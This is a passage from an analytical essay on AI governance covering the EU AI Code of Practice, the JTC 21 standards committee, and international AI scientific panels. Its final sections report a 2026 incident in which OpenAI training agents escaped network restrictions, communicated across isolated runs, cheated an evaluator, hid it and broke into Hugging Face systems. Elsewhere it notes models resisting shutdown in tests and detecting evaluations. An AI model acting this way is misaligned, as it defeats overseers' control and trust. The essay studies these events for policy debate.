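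Asking developers whether a test is feasible is reasonable, since they will run it. But in a private meeting they can also argue that a duty is unnecessary, with nobody who disagrees there to answer. The drafts do not show how much difference this made. Developers wanted several of the changes made between the second and third drafts, but the chairs also had good reasons for some of them, and the companies did not get loss of control or outside evaluation removed. Developers would have had influence even without the workshops, because they could refuse to sign the voluntary Code.

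### What Article 56 allows the Commission to do

Article 56 of the AI Act sets the rules for codes of practice and for what happens if one fails. A code must cover the Act's duties for general-purpose models, including identifying systemic risks and managing them in proportion to their severity and probability. The AI Office and a board of member-state representatives assess whether the code is adequate. The Commission can then approve it and give it general validity across the EU through an implementing act, a type of regulation the Commission adopts under an existing law.

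The Act set 2 May 2025 as the deadline for the Code. If no code was ready by 2 August 2025, or if the AI Office found it inadequate, the Commission could write common rules itself. That would have required another implementing act and a vote by a committee of national officials. The chairs finished the Code ten weeks after the May deadline and about three weeks before the August one.

This fallback changed the default outcome, which gave companies a reason to bargain over the draft instead of hoping for deadlock. The threat was limited, though, because the Commission "may" adopt common rules but does not have to, and adopting them would have taken months of drafting and enough support from member states. The Commission was also under pressure to simplify its digital laws, so a company could reasonably doubt that it would choose rules stricter than the Code.

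The companies' duties under the Act began to apply on 2 August 2025 whether or not either document existed, so failure to agree on a code would have left developers with no agreed way of showing that they complied. For a company that wants legal certainty, that may have been a more persuasive threat than the common rules. The Do Not Track group faced no similar threat.

The fallback also applied to the Code as a whole, not to individual companies. Once the AI Office and the board judged the Code adequate on 1 August 2025, a company could decline to sign without triggering common rules. It only had to show in another way that it complied with the Act.

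### Who signed

*General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)* records that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI and Anthropic had committed to signing by 30 July 2025. The Commission's first list, published in early August, named about two dozen companies, including Amazon and IBM. Many of the others were small firms with no model capable enough to fall under the safety chapter, so fewer companies took on duties about catastrophic risk than the length of the list suggests.

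Meta refused to sign the Code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. These absences matter because Meta and several Chinese companies had released some of the most widely used open models.

xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk, signed only the chapter on safety and security. It objected to other parts, particularly the one on copyright, and chose to show compliance with those parts of the Act in its own way. So the one company that split the Code in two accepted the half that deals with loss of control and rejected the half about present-day disputes with writers and artists. That counts against the idea that speculative risks were the main obstacle for large developers. They may also have found the safety chapter easy to accept because several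 of them already had frameworks of this kind, with thresholds they had chosen themselves.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Signatories accept in the Code's opening pages that following it is not conclusive evidence that they comply with the AI Act. The Commission checks whether signatories keep their commitments, while a company that has not signed has to explain its own methods and can expect more requests for information.

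A signatory must finalise its safety framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days. The signatory must then identify the risks, analyse them, and decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the process. It must review the framework at least once a year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works.

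The Commission said that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet put every commitment into practice as acting in good faith, and that the AI Office would help them catch up. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting a fine, it must take into account the company's commitments under the Code. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

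The AI Office now has to make judgements that the chairs avoided. If a company decides that a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing control of a model is acceptable, or that its tests put the chance at nearly zero, officials have to decide whether the justification is good enough. They will face the same lack of agreed test methods that Hugging Face complained about. They will also work mostly from confidential documents, while the people who argued over the drafts will see only what the company has to publish.

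## The European committee on AI standards

Outside its rules on general-purpose models, the AI Act mostly concerns high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to run a power grid. The legislators left the details of the requirements for these systems to harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021 to write standards for AI. JTC 21 needs the national standards bodies to approve each draft, whereas the chairs of the Code of Practice could keep a clause that participants disliked.

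The subject is unusual for a standards committee. *Bias baked in*, a January 2025 report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, cites Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, two academics at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, who observed that harmonised standards had never before been used to show compliance with fundamental rights. Earlier standards dealt with matters such as the flammability of toys. The report also cites the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, on the vagueness of the Act, which requires a system's remaining risk to be "acceptable" but does not define the term. The committee's experts therefore help to decide questions that legislators and judges usually settle, such as how much bias is too much.

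### Counting the members

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of participants, and their code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who said they belonged to JTC 21. It added people whose involvement was clear from other members' posts, and a few it found through conference profiles.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
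|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Of the 143 people identified, 55 per cent came from corporations or consultancies. Nearly a quarter of the corporate members worked for American companies, including four for Microsoft and four for IBM.

The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the number of registered experts at more than 200. This figure came from the standards bodies' online platform, which shows the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. It proves that the LinkedIn count was incomplete but does not establish the balance of interests. If the true total was 200, the combined share was between 39 per cent, if none of the missing 57 worked for a company or consultancy, and 68 per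 cent, if all of them did. Corporate Europe Observatory saw no reason to expect a bias in its method, but consultants who sell advice on the AI Act have a reason to mention the committee on LinkedIn.

The European Commission did not dispute that industry had a majority. It called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards, which need industry's input. But a year later, in February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

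That claim rests on a survey that the committee's own task group on inclusiveness ran in March 2025. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, 146 of the 195 eligible participants answered, and the task group could not guarantee that they were representative. The Commission did not define "independents". If the word includes self-employed consultants, the two counts may not conflict. Counting the 24 consultants in the LinkedIn sample as independents rather than as business reduces the business share from 55 to 38 per cent.

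Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes of meetings made public, under rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission replied that the conflict-of-interest rules for those groups would exclude every company that provides AI systems, and that releasing working documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, found no maladministration but suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness. Outsiders can't yet apply Boaz Miller's test of social diversity to an agreement in JTC 21, because nobody publishes who agreed to it.

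### What a headcount misses

A company with offices in several countries can join each country's standards body and send an expert to JTC 21 through each one. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries raised their hands and voiced very similar opinions, which looked like consensus until the expert realised that they all had the same line manager. Repeating an argument adds nothing to it under the IETF's rules, but in a committee organised by country, hearing it from several countries may look like broad international agreement.

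Only national bodies vote on the drafts, so the membership of their AI committees matters too. Kroet reports in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* that the corporate share of these committees was 56 per cent in France, 50 per cent in the United Kingdom and 58 per cent in the Netherlands. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. They had to present their national committee's agreed position, but delegates can still choose how hard to argue for it.

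Most members do little of the drafting. An officer in one national committee estimated that about twenty people there kept track of the work and at most five wrote standards. An expert from a non-profit needed nine months to get access to the documents. A group that campaigns against corporate lobbying gathered these accounts by interviewing a little over ten people, several of them anonymous. The accounts are good evidence of how a company could gain influence, but weaker evidence of how often this happens.

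The EU tries to compensate by funding four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, the environment and workers. Their yearly grants for all standards work range from about €366,000 for ETUC to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards. None of the four can vote, but some have gained influence in other ways. Small Business Standards convenes the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management. ANEC, the consumer organisation, has experts in every working group. ETUC chairs the inclusiveness task group, which began in January 2023. The task group has since held a workshop where civil society groups could question the editors of the risk-management draft (ETUC 2025).

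Large companies also lost the best-documented argument, in which they wanted JTC 21 to adopt an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as the quality management standard for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard. The Commission found it unsuitable, partly because it deals with risks to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. JTC 21 wrote its own standard instead. The dispute delayed the start of that work by more than a year, and some interviewees suspected that companies had wanted the delay. They offered no proof, and the delay would have hurt any company that wanted legal certainty.

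### Missed deadlines and a shortcut

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed. A second request moved the deadline to August 2026, when the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply. The committee's secretariat explained the delay to national officials in September 2025, in slides included in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). It said that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts were new to drafting. The third reason is awkward for the campaign to widen participation, because it means that some of the people who made the committee more inclusive also slowed its work.

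CEN and CENELEC's technical boards, which oversee all their committees, then intervened twice. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes both decisions. On 30 September the boards postponed any new project not directly linked to the Commission's request. Between 14 and 16 October they changed the procedure for the standards already under way.

Normally, a working group writes a draft and deals with comments on it between the enquiry vote and the final vote. The boards changed this by asking JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts, which would finish the six most delayed drafts and send them to the working groups "for information and final comments". They also allowed a standard to skip the final vote if the enquiry vote was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development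 of Standards* explains that, in that case, the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version.

The people in charge of several drafts objected to the shortened procedure. MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* reported that they asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the usual consensus process. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, says the procedure applied to drafts on trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and that drafters thought it likely to seriously harm standardisation. CEN-CENELEC answered that the measures were exceptional and temporary, that it had consulted the four funded organisations, and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone.

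The objectors had the better argument about consensus. A committee cannot reconcile conflicting views if it puts off comments until the standard has been published and companies can rely on it. Choosing people who were already active also favoured those whose employers could pay for their time. But the boards had a real problem. The committee was already months late, and companies might soon have had to obey a law without knowing how to show that they complied.

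Skipping the second vote may also have made the first one harder to win. A country that liked a draft apart from one serious flaw would normally vote yes and press for a correction before the second vote. If there might be no second vote, voting no is safer.

The committee's chair worked with the project leaders to plan how to carry out the decisions while taking their concerns into account. In November about 200 people registered for the committee's meeting in Copenhagen. There, according to ETUC, the Commission blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise and supported the boards.

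### The first standard

The quality management standard, EN 18286, was the first to reach the enquiry. Its working group had agreed on the text unanimously on 14 October 2025. The draft failed when the enquiry closed in January 2026, because too few national bodies had voted for it and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The committee received 1,288 comments. Experts in a working group speak for themselves, so their unanimous agreement did not commit the national bodies or show how much opposition there was.

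The draft therefore could not take the shortcut. Its editor prepared answers to the comments, the working group scheduled a five-day meeting in London for March, and the second vote closed in June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). On 19 October the Commission announced that it had listed the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, which gives it legal effect. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* called it the first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI. The working group had taken more than two years from the Commission's request to reach agreement, and the full procedure after that, including a failed vote, took about a year. The second vote was therefore probably not the main cause of delay.

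Other drafts are further behind. The working group on risk management had to review more than 400 requests to reconsider its answers to earlier comments. Its draft went to enquiry in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) forecasts publication in March 2027, several months after the boards' target of late 2026. The drafts on bias and datasets were not yet ready for the Commission's review in February 2026.

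Meanwhile, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for high-risk systems until standards and other support were available, but no later than a final date. Legislators amended the Act in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament has since updated.

Postponement was fair to companies that wanted to comply and had no standard to follow, but the original proposal would have created a bad incentive, because a company could have postponed its duties by helping to stall the committee. Under the old timetable, it would still have faced the law in August 2026. The Commission could have countered this incentive by threatening to write its own "common specifications", but in February 2026 it said it was not planning any. In October it proposed reforming standard-setting in general, with clearer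 deadlines and clearer rules on when it can use common specifications. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the reform aims to cut the average time for a standard from six years to four.

### Where catastrophic risk enters

None of these disputes was about catastrophe. The simplest explanation is that the Commission's request covers high-risk systems and not general-purpose models. JTC 21's risk-management draft deals with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, including effects on "society at large". Other drafts cover human oversight, robustness and cybersecurity. Some of this would help against loss of control, since an operator who can follow what a system is doing and interrupt it is better able to stop it if it becomes dangerous. But the request is about products sold for particular uses, so it would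 not cover a developer that lost control of a powerful model during training.

The pressure to finish made it harder to add anything. After 30 September 2025, the boards would have postponed a proposal for a standard on loss of control, whatever its merits, because the request did not include one. To save time, the working group on risk management had also set aside contributions to a catalogue of risks and planned to return to them in 2026. Loss of control would fit naturally in such a catalogue, but nothing in ETUC's account indicates that the contributions mentioned it.

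A lack of expertise is a smaller part of the explanation. The committee was short of experts even for ordinary subjects, and the group working on datasets asked for more contributions. But SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, had people in national delegations, and the Code's chairs found plenty of specialists when they needed them. JTC 21 could probably have found them too if the Commission had asked it to cover the subject.

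No public record shows a delegate proposing a clause on catastrophic risk in JTC 21, or another delegate blocking one. The minutes are confidential, so the missing record is weak evidence that neither happened. If companies kept the subject out, they more likely did so earlier, while legislators were negotiating the Act. Corporate Europe Observatory says that large developers lobbied during those negotiations to put the duties on businesses that use general-purpose models instead of on the companies that build them.

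The international committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, has a remit that covers AI in general, not just a narrow request. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was working on 48 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). Its projects include guidance on the risks of generative AI, a framework for evaluating large language models, and a document on red teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. None of the titles that ETUC lists mentions catastrophe or loss of control. But the list is only a selection, and a text on red teaming could cover dangerous capabilities even if its title doesn't mention them.

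ISO/IEC 42001, which SC 42 wrote, treats risk as risk to the organisation, and this may matter more than SC 42's list of projects. In the support condition above, a member who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10 per cent, and its harm at 1,000, accepts costs of up to 50 for a measure that halves the risk. A company that believes the same but counts only its own potential loss, say 10, accepts costs of only up to 0.5. That is the same limit as for a member who puts the probability at 0.1 per cent and counts all the harm. A company can lose no more than it owns, so a standard built around risks to the organisation will undervalue a catastrophe even if everyone on the committee fears one. An expert who sat on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that nobody in SC 42 had challenged this idea of risk until it caused trouble in JTC 21.

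SC 42's agenda also depends on what its members want to work on. Countries must promise experts for a new project, and many of those experts work for companies. When Corporate Europe Observatory wrote its report, a Huawei vice-president chaired the committee, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA led several working groups. One expert said that lobbying had kept many SC 42 texts as recommendations, because requirements cost companies money. The same pressure could discourage a demanding standard on loss of control, even if no one argues that the danger is imaginary.

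JTC 21 may still have to address loss of control. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard replaces it. If the Commission requests one, national bodies, including those that consider loss of control science fiction, will vote on whether the standard should cover it.

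## Scientific panels on AI

National bodies voting on a standard have to decide whether it should cover loss of control, but a scientific panel can avoid that choice by reporting that experts disagree. Two international panels now assess AI. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit in 2023, and the UN General Assembly created the other in 2025. Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second with the journalist Maria Ressa. The two panels differ a good deal in how they handle disagreement among their own members.

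### What happens when the advisers disagree

The first panel started with written rules for disputes. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the nations at the summit nominated 31 experts to advise the chair, and the UN nominated one more. The chair and the secretariat first tried to reach consensus among these advisers. If meetings did not produce consensus, the chair decided. The advisers then saw a near-final version of the report, and any who still disagreed could have their view printed in a footnote or an appendix. The chair also had the final say over the scope, the choice of writers and the wording.

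Each government's expert could therefore put an objection on the record, but only the chair, the sole veto player in Tsebelis's terms, could block a sentence.

The rules treat disagreement in the wider field separately. Reports must state where experts agree, and explain where and why they disagree. If an adviser doubts that AI could cause a catastrophe, the main text should present that doubt, and the adviser needs a note only if the text presents it badly.

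The UK government's interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (May 2024) has a section headed "Differing views", in which Ireland's nominee called the report's tone "excessively negative" and asked for more on rights and social effects. These complaints were about emphasis, not the likelihood of catastrophe. A chair can hardly settle such complaints by pointing to evidence, so recording them in a note was sensible. But the section is on page 86, after the conclusion, and many officials would have read only the executive summary.

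The rules covered only the interim and final versions of the first report, and the government said it should review the rules before any later report. By the 2026 edition, the nominees gave only technical feedback.

### Three descriptions of the same disagreement

Each edition describes what experts think about loss of control, in slightly different words.

| Edition | Systems of the time | Loss of control in future |
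|---|---|---|
| May 2024 (interim) | Broad consensus that they pose no significant risk of it | Some experts find it implausible, some find it likely, and some think it unlikely but severe enough to consider |
| January 2025 | Broad consensus that they lack the necessary capabilities | Some find it implausible, some find it likely, and some see a modest likelihood that deserves attention because of the severity |
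| February 2026 | They lack the capabilities but are improving in relevant areas | Some find it implausible, and others find it likely enough to merit attention because of the severity |

The middle group's estimate rose from low to modest in 2025, and in 2026 the writers merged that group with the most worried one. The merged group includes both people who expect a catastrophe and people who give it a 1 per cent chance but think that is enough to act on. Socolow complained that broad categories in climate reports can hide large disagreements in the same way.

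The explanation of the disagreement improved, however. In 2024 the writers said the disagreement was hard to resolve because researchers had no agreed method for estimating the likelihood. In 2026 they traced it to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and how people will deploy them. The later explanation is more useful to a committee, which can ask a member which of the three expectations is causing the disagreement.

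None of these descriptions gives the number of experts on each side. "Some" could mean one in twenty or nearly half. Surveys give rough figures, and a reader who knew that a large minority of AI researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more would probably read "some" differently.

### Company reviewers, a narrower scope and a missing country

AI companies did not review the interim report, which thanks five British organisations for comments, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Industry still had some involvement, because Japan had nominated Hiroaki Kitano of Sony as its adviser. Companies, including Meta, did review the 2025 edition. Developers can correct mistakes about their own models that outsiders would miss, but they can also press for milder wording. As reviewers they had no vote on the text, which limited that risk.

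The 2026 edition moved further from what Ireland's nominee had wanted. It narrowed its scope to "emerging risks" and dropped bias, privacy and other present harms, so its writers had less reason to argue about which risks matter most. It referred readers to the UN panel for the dropped subjects, and the argument then came up again there.

In 2024 Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce advised the chair on behalf of the United States. The 2026 list of nominating countries does not include the United States. The report did not need American consent, and American researchers still helped to write it. But the US government's absence weakened the report's authority, because that government oversees most of the companies that build the leading models.

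### Forty members without a published rule for disputes

The UN panel is formally called the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly appointed its 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, in February 2026. They serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, not as government representatives. The founding resolution limits the panel to non-military AI, which excludes one possible route to catastrophe.

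The resolution does not explain how the panel should adopt its rules of procedure. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* attributes this to political expediency, because governments could not agree on detailed principles. The climate and biodiversity panels leave such rules to a plenary of member states. Governments do not approve the UN panel's work line by line, as they do climate summaries, but the panel has not published anything like the British rules on what happens when members disagree.

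The two AI panels also overlap. Besides Bengio, at least three members of the UN panel worked on the 2024 interim report: Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee, Hoda Heidari as a writer and Teresa Ludermir as a senior adviser. The UN panel cites the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* several times, including for its account of how AI behaviour can diverge from human goals. Any agreement between the panels about loss of control is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two groups that had worked separately.

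### What the July 2026 report found

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, less than four months after the panel's first meeting. The members describe it as "a broad consensus" and add that no member is expected to endorse every point. That is realistic for a text written by forty people, but readers cannot tell which points lacked support or how many members withheld it.

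The panel found that the gap between improving AI capabilities and methods of managing them "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Novices might use AI for serious attacks, and people might lose control of autonomous systems. The panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI, and wrote that the risk of losing control of agents "grows significantly" as people give them more freedom to act. It reported that models in laboratory tests had violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and that leading models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

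Members could accept that last phrase for different reasons, because a risk can grow significantly and still be tiny, and the panel gave no probability. In a United Nations release at the launch, Bengio said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This is a claim about the burden of proof, and a sceptic can agree that there is no such guarantee but deny that one is needed.

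The panel's passages on loss of control do not mention the experts who find it implausible. The panel was much more open about disagreement in economics, giving forecasts that ranged from less than 1 per cent of extra productivity over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold. Its examples of questions on which science cannot yet draw confident conclusions include jobs, environmental effects and the use of AI by non-state groups to make biological weapons, but not loss of control. The General Assembly had asked for an account of disagreements as well as of consensus, and the panel did not give one for loss of control.

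### The Umeå criticism

A week later, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden made a similar complaint about the whole report. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that forty experts from different disciplines and regions are bound to disagree, and that the panel had played down these disagreements. They wanted it to publish how it reaches conclusions, how much agreement counts as consensus and how it treats minority positions. They also noted that the panel warns against relying on developers' own safety tests but takes much of its evidence about capabilities from developers and groups close to them.

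According to Klöver and Fanta, the ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to leave the EU's expert group if it kept its section on long-term concerns. She disclosed that she had also served on the UN body that recommended creating the new panel. A researcher who feared a catastrophe could ask for the same rules, so her scepticism about catastrophic risk doesn't weaken the procedural argument.

Their other main criticism is that the panel emphasized catastrophic risk and the most advanced models, covered existing harms in much less depth, and did not explain why. The first part is hard to reconcile with the report, most of which covers other subjects, such as the concentration of computing power, the thousands of languages that AI serves badly, children's rights, jobs and disinformation. Catastrophic risk takes up a few paragraphs, though some of them are in the executive summary.

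The complaint that the panel did not explain its choices is stronger, and later events have supported it. In July the panel gave examples of subjects for its shorter "thematic briefs", including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. It then made loss of control the subject of the first brief. The panel had reserved the right to respond to events, and a major event had occurred, but it has not published how it decides which events deserve a brief.

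Tech Policy Press' *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* objects to the panel's definition of AI, in which systems "perceive, learn and act". It argues that the definition reflects co-chair Bengio's concern with existential risk and draws attention away from the people who build the systems. Bengio's influence is fair to question because he leads both panels. But the panel also wrote that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm in the information ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that it erased human responsibility.

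### Funders and employers

The panel names its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector. As Tucker and colleagues pointed out, it does not disclose how much they gave or on what conditions, or publish declarations of its members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence of capture. Other scientific bodies offer models for handling interests: the European Medicines Agency publishes individual declarations in a searchable database, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports, and the climate panel has a committee review confidential forms.

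The criticism became more specific in September, when Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A conflict of interest does not prove that anyone changed a finding. Four days earlier the panel had publicly criticised OpenAI's security, which seems inconsistent with protecting a donor's investment, although critics who regard warnings about powerful AI as free advertising would not find that reassuring.

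The panel's press release that month stated that its secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that its findings are not subject to UN review or approval. The statement addresses interference by the UN, but not influence from donors' money or members' jobs, or who should run the secretariat. Governments had been unwilling to give that job to the UN's technology office, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, but the office now coordinates the secretariat, with staff from other UN agencies.

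Some members also have outside interests in the panel's subject. Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026) identifies one member as a senior director at Google DeepMind and another as a principal research scientist at Microsoft. Companies could only comment on drafts of the *International AI Safety Report*, but their employees are full members of this panel. Bengio has a different interest. The panel's *Panel Members* page lists him as co-president of LawZero, which has more reason to exist if the usual kind of AI is dangerous.

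Forty experts without such ties would be hard to find. Even Tech Policy Press, which published these critiques of the panel, has disclosed receiving money from the Omidyar Network. Individual declarations would at least let readers check whether members with similar interests took the same side.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face reported that someone had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that its AI agents were responsible. The UN panel examined the case in its first brief. It published an unedited version on 21 September, two months after OpenAI's disclosure. The climate panel took much longer to respond to the break-up of Larsen B.

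The panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* page describes how, between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions and communicated between runs meant to stay separate. They cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of both companies' systems without a human directing the individual steps. The panel relied on the companies' disclosures and an independent investigation by METR, the testing organisation featured in the forecasting study.

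The known damage was small. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and the company found no sign that anyone had altered its public models.

In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel called neglect of basic cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but its more serious concern was how agents are trained. It warned that agents trained with today's methods can end up pursuing goals that nobody gave them, breaking safety rules they have recognised and hiding what they do. Developers train agents by rewarding results, so an agent can learn to exploit a flaw in the scoring, or to interfere with the scoring itself, instead of doing the task. More capable agents can find and hide such tricks more easily. Bengio said that three conditions researchers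 had long warned about had now come together outside a laboratory: the agents had a misaligned goal, they were capable enough to pursue it, and nothing around them prevented it.

The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It did not predict a severe case or estimate its probability or timing. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but made no recommendations. It warned that stopping these agents does not show that people could stop more capable ones. This position is careful, but the press release includes the broader claim that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One incident in an exercise designed to make agents hack is weak support for such a general claim, even alongside the other research the panel cites.

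The brief covers disagreement better than the July report. It states that some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible while others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and that nobody has a reliable estimate. The panel did not say whether the earlier criticism prompted this change.

### Did the incident change anyone's mind?

The critics who published responses mostly kept their positions. In October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the system had not failed, because harmful shortcuts become the logical route when a developer gives agents a fixed goal, removes the legitimate options and leaves the norms weak. They blamed OpenAI's oversight and wanted the panel to concentrate on legal liability. Newport argued similarly in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue* that the agents were taking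 a hacking test, so OpenAI had designed them to get past restrictions and break into servers. Newport considered the company's sloppiness the real problem.

Other objections concerned language. Tucker and colleagues criticised the panel for writing that agents "willingly took the risk" of losing their reward for the benefit of the group, although the panel stated that such words do not imply a humanlike mind. In a newspaper column republished by her university, Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB in Brussels, objected to a podcaster's talk of successive "AI civilisations".

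People worried about catastrophic AI risk took the incident as confirmation of their concerns. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, has ranked loss of control as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. Its *'Warning shots' for AI* states that "arguments that were once theoretical are now being borne out by reality".

Newport's explanation works well for the break-in, because the exercise rewarded breaking in. It works less well for cheating the evaluator and hiding it, which OpenAI presumably did not want. Tucker and colleagues' explanation does cover the cheating, but it is close to what the panel means by misalignment, which is agents pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions because of how people trained them. The panel defines loss of control by what people can still do about a system, so under that definition it matters little whether the agents had anything like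 intentions.

The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about remedies. Liability works well for an incident of this size, since the victim is easy to identify and the company can pay. It works less well, as the panel pointed out, when losses are too large for one firm to cover, and a catastrophe would be such a case.

Similar incidents elsewhere have not settled the question either. 80,000 Hours counts disclosures from two other laboratories after OpenAI's. One of them, Anthropic, reported that its models had broken into real systems after a misconfiguration connected a supposedly simulated test to the internet. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in those cases. Each side can again find support for its view, one in the human error of misconfiguring the test and the other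 in the models' disregard of the evidence.

Two people can reason consistently and still draw different conclusions from the same event. Suppose a test of a hacking agent ends in a break-in. A worried researcher who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10 per cent, and thinks such an incident is twice as likely if a catastrophe is coming, should raise that estimate to about 18 per cent. A sceptic who puts the probability at 0.1 per cent, and thinks careless tests would end in break-ins either way, should not change it. The incident then widens the gap between them.

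The incident also falls short of the kind of METR finding which sceptics in the forecasting study said would shift their views. OpenAI's agents did alarming things, but people stopped them. Hugging Face itself, which had dismissed loss of control in 2025, could still argue that this was only a security breach.

These published reactions come from a few people, and those who write about an incident usually have a position to defend. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts about AI catastrophe in May and June 2026, just before the disclosures. Asking the same experts again would be a much better test of whether sceptics have changed their minds.

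### Agreeing on research in Singapore

Singapore brought AI safety researchers together in April 2025 and May 2026 to agree on which research problems matter most, avoiding the question of how likely a catastrophe is. The first Singapore Consensus grouped these problems into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updated the list to reflect more capable autonomous agents and growing misuse.

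This kind of agreement requires much less of the participants. Somebody who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 per cent wants better ways to detect a deceptive model because the danger may be close, while somebody who puts it at 0.1 per cent may want the same research because it could show that the fear is exaggerated, or because deceptive models are bad products. Narayanan and Kapoor, who favour research before drastic policies, could accept the same list as Bengio, who wants to act now. Research also costs far less than halting a product, so only the most dismissive members would find it too expensive.

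The agreement is therefore limited. People who attend a conference on AI safety already think the subject deserves study, so their consensus reveals little about the wider field. A list of priorities also doesn't settle how much money each should get. The forecasting study found that sceptics and concerned participants mostly wanted different evidence. Most importantly, the agreement leaves open what governments should do while the research is under way, which is where the two sides disagree most.

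### Two-thirds votes and published dissent

One proposal is for the UN panel to decide disputed findings by a two-thirds vote and publish the dissent beside the result. This would replace the vague claim of broad consensus with a number and stop one or two members from holding up a finding. It would also provide the stated threshold and visible minority positions that Tucker and colleagues requested.

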